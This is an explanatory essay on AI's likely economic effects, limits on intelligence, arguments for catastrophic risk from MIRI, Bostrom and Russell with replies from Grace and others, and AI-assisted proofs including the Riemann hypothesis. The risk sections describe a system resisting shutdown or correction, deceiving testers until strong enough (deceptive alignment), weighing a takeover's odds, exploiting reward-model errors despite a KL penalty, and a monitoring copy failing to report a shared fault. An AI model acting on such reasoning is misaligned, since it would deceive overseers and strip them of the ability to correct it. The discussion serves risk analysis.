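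Smith replies that some apparent randomness may be order that people can't perceive. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language with little success, then language models learned to write fluently without anyone finding them. He suspects that turbulence, or parts of economics, may contain similar regularities, too diffuse for one person to grasp or explain to another. Elections are a fair test but a slow one, because there are few of them and a good forecaster can be unlucky several times in a row.

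### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument in *AI as Normal Technology* is about what happens after a system works. In a talk outlining the essay, Narayanan separates invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces a new method, such as a language model. Innovation turns it into a product, such as a code editor. Diffusion begins when people adopt the product and continues as they change how they work to use it. Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

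Even if a program reads X-rays better than any doctor, a hospital still has to connect it to its records, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and decide what the radiologists will do instead. Improving the program does not by itself shorten any of these steps. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes the resulting forecast that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

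The forecast doesn't depend on AI research stalling. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, since one product release shouldn't change anyone's view of the long run. By the same logic, impressive new models don't refute the essay. Only faster adoption, or benefits that arrive without adoption, would count against its forecast.

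Two objections seem strong. First, an agent that can do a job unaided needs less reorganisation around it than a tool does, and a new firm built around such agents need not wait for old firms to change. Second, *ai is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that effects that arrive gradually "at first" may not stay gradual or resemble those of earlier technologies.

### Limits on any intelligence

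Some constraints would hold however people organised themselves. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds that apply even to a superintelligence.

| Limit | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | Today's chips use far more, so computing can still become much cheaper |
| Real time | Nobody can observe five-year survival in less than five years | A blood test might predict survival sooner |
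| Manipulation of matter | Concrete takes weeks to reach its design strength | Builders may find a material that sets faster |
| Ignorance | Small errors in measuring today's weather grow until the forecast is useless | Average rainfall remains predictable |
| Complexity | No known method quickly finds the lowest-energy fold of every possible protein chain | AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many natural proteins well |
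| Logic | No program can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop | Programmers can prove that a particular program stops |

The theorems about complexity and logic cover every possible case, including the hardest, but an engineer needs to solve only the case at hand, and an approximate answer is often good enough. Natural proteins are also easier cases than arbitrary chains, because evolution has favoured proteins that fold reliably. Genewein and colleagues point out that practical methods often do well with far less computing than the worst case requires.

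Missing measurements can be a harder obstacle to overcome, because no amount of thinking replaces them. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because an error takes about ten doublings to grow a thousandfold.

Genewein and colleagues concede that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or restore the pre-industrial climate. Over the next few decades, the most important limits are probably real time and the handling of physical materials, since they make up much of the (1 − s) in the speed-up formula.

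### Ways round the slow steps

The formula treats the slow part of a project as fixed. If AI also makes that part m times shorter, the whole project speeds up by

1 / ((1 − s)/m + s/k)

With s at 0.5 and k at 100, shortening the slow part fourfold raises the overall speedup from just under 2 to about 7.7. Much of the disagreement is therefore about m, the factor by which the slow part is shortened, and people who expect large gains have four ways to increase it.

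**Running work in parallel.** A laboratory can test a hundred molecules as quickly as one if it has enough equipment. This helps when no test depends on the result of another. When each result determines the next experiment, the laboratory has to wait for it or prepare for every outcome. Running a sequence of ten experiments all at once, when each has two possible results, would take 1,023 experiments to cover every branch. Good guesses about the results would reduce that number a lot, so a system that understands the subject well gains more from parallel work.

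Simulations can replace experiments where scientists know the equations and computers can solve them accurately enough, as with the flow of air over most of a wing. They work much less well for living bodies, economies and societies, which Genewein and colleagues give as examples of systems that may resist precise simulation.

Choosing better experiments can shorten a project even if each experiment takes as long as before. If a team usually needs eight three-month rounds to find a working design and a better researcher needs two, the time falls from two years to six months. Halving measurement noise also cuts the number of repeats needed to a quarter. These savings are largest where people now search by trial and error. They run out when only one unavoidable test remains, or when no one could have inferred the result from existing data.

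**Building more physical capacity.** Smith stresses that robots, like computers, are capital, so an economy can build more of them. In Kording and Marinescu's model, doubling physical production doubles the ceiling on output. America's capital grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. Robots that could build factories and more robots might double it far sooner.

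Robot prices so far give this hope only modest support. The average industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline is slowing. Kording and Marinescu accept that robots might one day replace people in physical work on a large scale, but they expect the bottleneck would then move to whatever tasks machines still couldn't do profitably.

Know-how is another obstacle. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors for chipmaking machines that are so smooth that, if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre. Smith argues that nobody could write down how to make them, because the skill consists of countless small tricks spread across the workforce. He thinks AI could learn these tricks from sensor data and quickly suggest improvements. That is plausible for processes with short, cheap trials, but each suggestion for the mirrors would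 still need a test on real glass.

Physical expansion is therefore most promising where machines can make other machines from plentiful materials. It would start slowly because existing factories have to build the first generation of machines. Adding robots also wouldn't overcome a town's opposition to a mine.

### Whether a slow world would also slow catastrophe

If building factories, running trials and waiting for results delay the benefits of AI, they may also delay a catastrophe. A system trying to seize power would need electricity, chips and some way to act in the world, and for now people supply all of these. But this is reassuring only if causing harm takes as many slow steps as producing benefits.

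Causing harm often takes fewer steps than building something useful. Jones notes that failure at one critical task can ruin a whole project, which makes it easier to break things than to build them. A machine with 100 essential parts, each 99% likely to be sound, has a 37% chance of working. Someone who wants to disable it needs only one faulty part, and there is a 63% chance that at least one exists. Developing a medicine also requires regulatory approval and trial volunteers, while an attacker can skip safety tests and consent.

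The comparison comes out differently for different kinds of harm.

An attack on software is almost all thinking, so s is close to 1. If thinking made up 95% of the work, AI could make the attack up to 20 times faster. Writing the repair is mostly thinking too, but hospitals and power companies have to test and install it on machines they can't easily switch off. If testing and installing took half the defenders' time, AI could make the defense at most twice as fast.

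Making an engineered pathogen requires laboratory work, which slows the attacker and leaves chances to detect the work. Once released, the pathogen copies itself and needs no factory, while a vaccine has to go through trials, manufacture and delivery to billions of people. After release, the slow steps therefore hinder mostly the defenders.

Defenders have better odds against weapons that need scarce materials and large plants. An AI system might improve the design of a nuclear weapon, but somebody would still have to produce the uranium or plutonium, which takes years and is hard to hide. An attacker with stolen material or access to an existing arsenal would avoid most of that delay.

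A large civilisation is harder for an attacker to destroy because it has many hospitals, farms and governments, and it doesn't collapse when one fails. If a catastrophe required ten independent systems to fail, and an attacker had an even chance of breaking each, all ten would fail about once in a thousand attempts. That estimate holds only if the systems fail independently, and ten power companies that run the same faulty software could all fail together.

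Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by the blogger oliviahelens. They also warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Forms of resilience such as spare capacity, varied software and fast vaccine production are worth having in either case. But building resilience takes physical work, and defenders would have to do much of it before the attackers' thinking became fast and cheap.

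The ways around the slow steps also create safety risks. Robots that could build factories without people would make greater prosperity possible, but they would also let a misaligned system do physical work that it currently needs people to do.

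## The case that benefit and catastrophe grow from the same capability

Delays in the physical world might slow a catastrophe, but some researchers think the danger would still grow with each gain in capability, because the same abilities produce both the benefits and the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their research group, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hold this view. Nick Bostrom argued for it in *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Stuart Russell, author of the most widely used AI textbook, has made similar arguments.

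The case has three parts, any of which could be wrong without affecting the others. First, skill at finding plans is useful for any goal. Second, almost any goal gives a planner reason to gain resources and to keep people from stopping it. Third, the harder a system pursues an imperfect measure of what people want, the more that measure overstates how much of it they get.

In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. They want a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, starting with an "off switch", the legal powers and hardware monitoring that governments would need to shut down the leading projects. Russell told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that AGI could cause catastrophe, including human extinction.

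### Planning skill serves any goal

A planner searches for steps that would bring about a specified outcome. The search depends on knowledge of how the world works, and it runs the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. A program that ranks molecules by how badly they damage the liver lets a chemist discard the worst candidates, but someone else could use the same ranking to choose poisons.

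In 2012 Bostrom generalised this as the orthogonality thesis, which is that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. In their review *Artificial Intelligence: Arguments for Catastrophic Risk*, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) point out that by intelligence Bostrom means skill at finding the best means to an end. On that definition the thesis is hard to deny, since learning more chemistry doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to heal people.

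The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that much, but argue that a system could threaten humanity only if it had a richer kind of intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. They expect such a system to seek ethical consistency, so it might not keep a monstrous goal. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have had this richer intelligence and still threatened large parts of humanity without giving up their goals.

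The AI researcher Ben Goertzel raises a better objection. He argues that the thesis describes which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but safety depends on the goals real systems end up with. Human intentions, training data and technical limits all constrain those goals. MIRI replies that most possible goals leave no room for people, and that current training is too imprecise to instill one of the few that do. The thesis can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't cover how training shapes goals.

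It does support MIRI's claim that a dangerous system would have no separate harmful component for engineers to find and remove, because it would use the same skills to overcome a disease as to overcome a security guard. That is enough to make misuse a serious worry. The argument needs its second part to show that a system might cause harm without anyone directing it to.

### Why almost any goal makes power useful

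The chess program Stockfish captures pieces and restricts its opponent's moves because doing so helps it win. This requires no hostility. Russell has compared AI systems with chess programs to explain how an AI system could cause human extinction.

A system whose goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire assistants or rent computers. It would prove no more theorems if somebody switched it off, and very few if somebody changed its goal to composing music. Money, continued operation and an unchanged goal therefore all help it, although it values none of them for their own sake. The *instrumental convergence thesis*, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed, holds that such things, called instrumental goals, help with a wide variety of final goals.

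A better planner finds more ways to get what its goal requires. MIRI adds that long projects demand persistence, because plans often go wrong and a system can finish a large task only if it notices obstacles, works around them and keeps going. A person who tries to stop such a system is then another obstacle to work around.

Some of the proposed instrumental goals are doubtful. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI system might avoid improving itself, because it couldn't be sure that the improved version would keep its goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined several proposed instrumental goals and found that only some plausibly qualify. Bales and colleagues note that Gallow treats a system's desires as drawn at random from all possible desires, which isn't how real training produces them.

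How hard it is to gain power matters more than how useful power would be. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument for existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, Grace (2022) accepts that ruling the universe would help with nearly any goal. It would help her find romance, for instance, but it is so hard and expensive that trying would be absurd. An AI system might find it much easier, but she thinks it is an open question whether it would be easy enough to make a takeover the best plan.

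Whether a system would gain by trying to seize control depends on its chance of success and on how much of its goal it can achieve within the limits people set. Suppose it can achieve 95% of its goal within those limits, while an attempt to seize control would achieve everything if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 95%. Now suppose the goal has no natural end, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and staying within the limits achieves only 1% of what the system could do with all the world's computers. An attempt is then worthwhile at any chance above 1%.

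Greater capability makes a takeover more likely to succeed, which supports MIRI's argument. But it also lets the system achieve more within the limits, so a system with a modest goal may have almost nothing to gain from a takeover. Goals with an early deadline are safer for a similar reason. Grace points out that a player who only wants to win the timed chess game in front of her shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess lessons. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to train systems that do.

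Grace also questions whether useful systems would pursue goals so thoroughly. She imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of rules of the form "if this, then do that". It would reliably produce a tidy house, yet it would never look for a new way to get one, such as locking out the children. She thinks customers would often prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules. (Whether people could build very capable systems without goals is the subject of a later section.)

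Some theorists reply that inconsistent systems would face pressure to become consistent. A system that prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples would pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit it started with and less money. They argue that capable systems will avoid such losses by coming to act as if they were maximising a single quantity. Bales and colleagues report that recent work disputes the link between avoiding these losses and maximising anything. Grace adds that a system might fix one inconsistency by creating another.

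A system that had gained power might keep people around if they were useful. Economists teach that a country that is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one, but this assumes that the weaker side keeps its property and that the stronger side can't get more by taking it. MIRI notes that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, because replacing them had become more profitable.

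### Optimising an imperfect measure

The third part of the case is that people can rarely tell a machine exactly what they value, so they give it a proxy, such as a test score, a sales figure or a rating. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

Searching harder often doesn't make things worse, although the law sounds as if it must. Suppose each option's proxy score is its true value plus an independent error, and the value and the error each follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system examines some number of options and picks the one with the highest score.

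With 10 options, the winner's expected score is about 2.2. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the expected true value is about 1.1. With 1,000 options, the expected score is about 4.6 and the expected true value about 2.3. The score now overstates the true value by 2.3 rather than 1.1, which is consistent with the argument. But people are better off, because the true value they get has also doubled.

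The result is very different if the error is heavy-tailed, which means that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly with its size than any exponential curve. If the true values stay as before but the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1, then one option in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100.

| Options searched | Expected true value of the winner, normal error | Expected true value of the winner, heavy-tailed error |
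|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

In the right-hand column, more search makes the outcome worse. Among a million options, the largest error is probably around a thousand, while the best true value is only about 5. So the search nearly always picks the option with the largest error, and that option's true value is no better than that of one chosen at random.

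*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of options that score above a threshold falls to the average as the threshold rises. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit. In the first case the system ends up no worse than if nobody had searched, so "catastrophic" is a strong word for it. The theorem explains how a benefit can vanish, but a disaster would require some further cause.

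They also examine a common safeguard. Developers often train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second program that predicts which replies people would prefer. They penalise the language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, in the hope that it won't stray to places where the scores are wrong. The penalty depends on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

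where Q(x) is the original model's probability of giving reply x and P(x) is the trained model's.

If the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, a model can get around this penalty by exploiting the error very rarely. For example, the reward model might mistakenly give a million points to a reply that the original model would produce once in a trillion times. If the trained model gives that reply once in 100,000 times, its average score rises by 10 points, while the divergence is less than 0.0002. Its other replies are no better or worse than before, so the higher score doesn't reflect any real improvement.

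Kwa and colleagues tested whether current reward models have errors like this. They scored tens of thousands of random strings and ordinary replies with two open reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so unlikely that using it in 1% of replies would have meant a divergence of about 13, while raising the average score by only about 0.02. However, they couldn't search every string, and they warn that future measures may behave differently. Profits from trading shares, for example, are heavy-tailed. A developer could cap the score, but then a trading system would not be penalized any further for a ruinous loss beyond the cap.

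Their reassuring theorems also require the error to be independent of true value, and they think this is false in practice. In one of their examples without independence, the proxy measures very good and very bad options exactly but makes random errors about mediocre ones. A search for extremely high scores then finds mediocre options whose errors inflated their scores, even though the tails are light and the errors average zero.

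### Goals that leave something out

A proxy can do more damage when it omits something people care about, because a system may sacrifice whatever is omitted. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the example of a website that recommends videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of the content and the well-being of the community. These four compete for limited attention, which is modeled by capping the sum of their squares at 100.

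Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each, for a total value of 16. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, because these are easier to measure. At first the total rises, reaching its highest possible value of 20 when all four are at 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two are at 0, and the total has fallen to about 14. A weaker system that stopped when all four were at 5 would have done more good.

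The loss is small here because nothing can fall below 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large if a big enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or bad, and if at least one of the things the goal omits can fall low enough. Under these conditions, pursuing any fixed goal that leaves something out eventually makes people worse off, whichever things the designers included and whatever method the system uses.

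The result makes the strong assumptions that the system optimises without limit and that nobody changes its goal along the way. Real systems may run out of time, money or permission long before the losses start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss if they keep changing the goal. They tell the system to improve the things that matter most at the moment, and they revise that list as conditions change. This works if the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than people can react. The system also must not interfere with their ability to revise the goal.

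In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell similarly argues that developers should build machines that are uncertain about what people want, instead of machines with fixed objectives. Such a machine has a reason to ask people what they want. It also has a reason to let them switch it off, because their wish to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

The second and third parts of the argument reinforce each other. People need to correct a system because its goal is imperfect, but pursuing that goal gives the system a reason to resist correction. A very capable system might be able to resist effectively, whereas a weak one can't do much.

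### When the first failure may be the last

Engineers usually make things like bridges and aircraft safe by learning from failures and improving the next design. MIRI argues that this method does not work for a superintelligence, because the first serious failure could leave nobody able to try again. Developers can test weaker systems repeatedly, since people survive the mistakes. But at some point they must rely on what they have learned in a situation where a mistake could be fatal, and that step has to work the first time.

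A first attempt can succeed if nearly everything has been tested beforehand. Before the first Moon landing, astronauts flew a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and came back. Conditions on the Moon did not depend on whether anyone was testing, but an AI system's behaviour might, because a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to achieve them. Bostrom discussed this possibility in 2014, and researchers now call it deceptive alignment. MIRI compares testing such a system to judging whether someone would abuse power by watching them play a board game.

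Suppose developers think there is a 50% chance that their system has acceptable goals, and it passes a long series of tests. If a system with bad goals would fail the series 90% of the time, passing raises the chance that the goals are acceptable to about 91%. But if such a system would recognise the tests and always pass them, the chance stays at 50%, however many tests the developers run.

So the argument is strongest for systems that can tell a test from real use and have a reason to deceive. People could learn a lot about other faults from weaker systems. If capability rises slowly, each new system is only a little stronger than one people have already studied, and the first attempts at deception would probably come from systems too unskilled to succeed. People could study those attempts, provided they noticed them and took the time.

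How much time they would have therefore matters. MIRI expects little, and points out that within a year, Go programs went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Progress in chess was much slower. Grace dates amateur-level programs to the 1950s, and no program beat the world champion in a match until 1997. If AI research as a whole progressed more like chess, people would live for years with systems near human level and could use them to prepare for stronger ones. Even then, someone would have to decide, for the first time, to trust a system that could win if it turned on them.

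### Whether growing danger rules out safety

Even if all three parts of the argument are right, it doesn't follow that nobody can have the benefits safely. Let a system bring a gain of G if it does what people intended and a loss of L if it doesn't, and let p be the chance that it doesn't. On average people come out ahead if

p < G / (G + L)

If a more capable system makes both the gain and the loss ten times as large, the acceptable level of p stays the same. If gain and loss start out equal, and the gain doubles while the loss grows tenfold, the limit falls from 50% to about 17%. What matters, then, is how fast the loss grows compared with the gain, and whether p rises or falls. (An average is a poor guide when the loss would be permanent, and a later section discusses how much risk the benefits could justify, including Bostrom's 2026 paper on the question.)

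Defence may keep pace with attack, because the planning skill used to find a weakness in a computer network can also help to repair it. If each attempted attack has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 10%. If AI lets them make 10,000 attempts, it rises to 63%. But if defenders use the same AI to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, it returns to about 10%.

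Grace describes a world in which AI strengthens both sides of many contests. Brilliant AI prosecutors face brilliant AI defence lawyers, which leaves trials much as they were, and companies go through a few rounds of attack and defence before they settle into a new balance. She offers this only as a possibility, and she guesses that machines have a lot of room to surpass people. She adds that an AI agent should be compared with people who have equally advanced AI tools, not with people as they are today.

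This reply works well against misuse as long as defenders get the technology about as early as attackers and can deploy fixes as quickly. It works less well against misalignment, because the defenders' systems may have the same fault. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, and both learned the same wrong goal, the monitoring copy may not report what it detects. Defenders would need tools they had independent reason to trust. MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many routes to power at once and would need only one to work.

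**Harm may grow more slowly than intelligence.** Grace argues that people owe most of their power to society, not to their own minds. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann on the team. A machine somewhat cleverer than any person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society, and it might lack the money, legal rights and allies that let people use what society has built.

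This is a good argument about a single machine slightly above human level, but MIRI has something much stronger in mind. Its minimum is a nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which would do about 190 years of thinking every week. MIRI accepts that experiments would keep technology from advancing at that speed. Still, a population that large and fast would itself be a society, so Grace's comparison with one person no longer applies. Grace herself thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating. Bales and colleagues add that people might hand over power willingly, as when an army lets AI control its drones.

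Grace also tests the argument by applying it to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from what people want, seek money and influence, and can do things no individual can. By the same reasoning, they should have destroyed humanity, but they haven't. The obvious reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak secrets or quit. Corporations also can't copy their best employees or think thousands of times faster than the governments that regulate them. Grace answers that the argument should then include these differences. The danger would come from capable systems that don't depend on people, so a company would avoid some of it by keeping its systems dependent on people.

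**Propensity may improve with capability.** A better learner should form a more accurate idea of what people value. Yudkowsky had warned earlier that human values are fragile. If a system left out one component, such as people's dislike of boredom, the future it rated best might be a single pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that learning systems don't make errors of that kind. Programs trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. She expects a system that learns human values from many examples to make only small errors. People also differ in their values, so a small error needn't be a disaster.

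MIRI answers that a system can know what people value without pursuing it. It can pass an ethics test because it has learned which answers the examiners want. MIRI compares training to evolution, which selected people for having descendants but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste guided people to nutritious food until they became clever enough to invent junk food. Similarly, a system might acquire goals that match its makers' wishes during training but depart from them once it has new options. Grace accepts that her reply would fail if training produced a system that only pretended to share human values, since its real goals could then be almost anything.

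The comparison with evolution has limits too. Evolution could select only on survival and reproduction, and it provided no way to examine people's motives or correct them in mid-life. Developers can choose the training examples, look for unwanted behaviour and train again. Whether that is enough depends on how training forms goals, and none of these arguments can establish that from first principles. Bales and colleagues consider the main questions unsettled. Grace thinks existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern but doesn't see how anyone could conclude that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

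## What AI systems have delivered so far in design, planning and action

If the case for large gains is right, better AI systems should already be producing some results that people wanted and could not get. They are doing so in pure mathematics, where in November 2026 a mathematician working with an AI system released a proof of the field's most famous open conjecture. There is much less evidence of such results in medicine, research and business.

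### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, which are divisible only by 1 and themselves, become rarer among larger numbers, and a standard formula estimates how many lie below any limit. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula overestimates that count by only 38,263. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked such errors to the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs. Each complex number has a real part and an imaginary part. The function is zero at the negative even integers and at infinitely many other points, and Riemann's hypothesis is that all those other points have a real part of exactly 1/2. If he was right, the error in the prime count never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, and for a trillion it must be below about 1.1 million.

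Claude, Anthropic's AI model, made a smaller advance in August 2026. Mathematicians had already proved that slightly more than 5/12 of these zeros, about 41.6%, lie where Riemann expected. An unreleased version of Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic says this was an unintended by-product of asking the model to settle the hypothesis itself. The paper lists Claude as its author (Claude 2026). According to a note on its first page, the argument is the model's, and Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the work. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge, studied the result and took responsibility for communicating it.

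The two main tools in that paper had been available for more than twenty years. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, asks whether somebody could have combined them 26 years before Claude did. The result also did not seem to bring a full proof of the Riemann hypothesis nearer. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

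Three months later, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a full proof, which he had worked on with an internal version of Claude for about six weeks. He published a four-page note and 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions.

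**The idea behind the proof**

Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a polynomial that is zero many times over at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats. If its degree is 1,000 and it is zero ten times over at every point, there can be at most 100 points.

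These repeats, called multiplicity, come from differentiating the polynomial. Nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way, but divisibility offers a substitute. A whole number divisible by 2^20 is either zero or at least about a million in size, so showing that a number is both highly divisible and small proves that it is zero. *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, a report on the Czech technology site Root.cz, describes a similar tension between divisibility and size as one of the proof's central ideas.

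In his note, Alpöge says the plan to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" problem was his, and that he found the corresponding situation for the real one. He credits Claude with the step he expects to astonish other mathematicians. That step uses theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one mathematical setting to another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for numbers up to a million.

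This account of who did what is based on Alpöge's memory and a timeline that Claude compiled for him. Antena 3's *Un matematician spune că a rezolvat cu AI unul dintre marile mistere*, drawing on *The Washington Post*, reported that it was unclear at first how much each had contributed or how much computing they had used. Since he was a student, Alpöge had been learning every tool that might bear on the problem, so the proof doesn't show that someone without his training could have got it from the same system. But he admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used, so Claude did more than carry out his instructions.

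On 21 November, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which support the Lean language and its main mathematical library, issued a joint statement on the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they declared "full confidence" in the proof and certified that both the statement of the hypothesis and its proof are correct. Certifying the statement matters because a valid proof of a subtly different claim would not settle the hypothesis. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

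Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the work on his university's computers. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Rubinstein ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but published the scripts so that others could repeat them. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked the proof. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte proof file.

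International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that no human fully understands the proof yet, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard pointed out. He was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

Many reports mention a written version of the proof of more than 250,000 pages, but Alpöge later said that this was a joke, as Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports. He also admitted that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". On 25 November his colleague Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic, again working with Claude, released a version about 230 times shorter. It has 76,000 lines, and a more readable edition has 300,000. Rubinstein and Sutherland checked the compact edition. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that even a shortened computer proof is very different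 from an argument written for mathematicians to study.

Explanations in ordinary mathematical language remain incomplete. Rubinstein's 265-page draft reduces the hardest part to thirteen assumptions that it does not prove outright. Two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, follow the argument step by step, but AI did much of the writing and nobody has independently reviewed them in full.

The shortest account is a six-page note that Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published on 2 December with help from ChatGPT. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) explains how it works. Holtz takes a weighted sum over the primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She multiplies the sample at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the resulting average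 stays below a certain ceiling, because a single zero in the wrong place would make the average swing above it. The note doesn't prove that the average stays below the ceiling, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for that.

By December no journal had published a complete account. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each of seven "Millennium" problems, including this one, had not decided whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians.

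People may also have reached the result without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Mathematicians are still working through that draft (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). If Masullo's proof holds up, AI brought the result forward by months at most, though AI would still have needed only six weeks to do what took people 167 years.

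### Navier–Stokes and the October manuscripts

The Riemann proof followed a quick series of others. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which Williams calls the first somewhat famous problem to be solved this way. In September the company claimed to have solved a Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how liquids and gases flow. The problem is, roughly, whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth. ENTER.CO says that 10,000 AI systems, working in parallel at a reported cost of $15 million, helped solve part of the problem, but TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) and Williams both describe it as solved.

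OpenAI checked its 166-page paper in Lean in 17 hours. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to translate it into Lean, or 800 hours a page, assuming that a page of research takes 20 times as much effort as a page of an undergraduate textbook. He concludes that the cost has fallen by a factor of about ten thousand. But he compares hours of human labour with elapsed time. If all 10,000 systems had run for the full 17 hours, they would have worked 170,000 hours in total, more than his estimate for people. The process clearly saved time, but any financial saving depends on what the systems cost to run.

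Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, in which Williams counts 706 significant results. One is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros some fixed distance from the edge of the region where they can lie. The mathematician Terence Tao called the proof the "biggest advance on the subject in 50 years", according to TechSpot. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and that OpenAI warned that results without them might contain errors.

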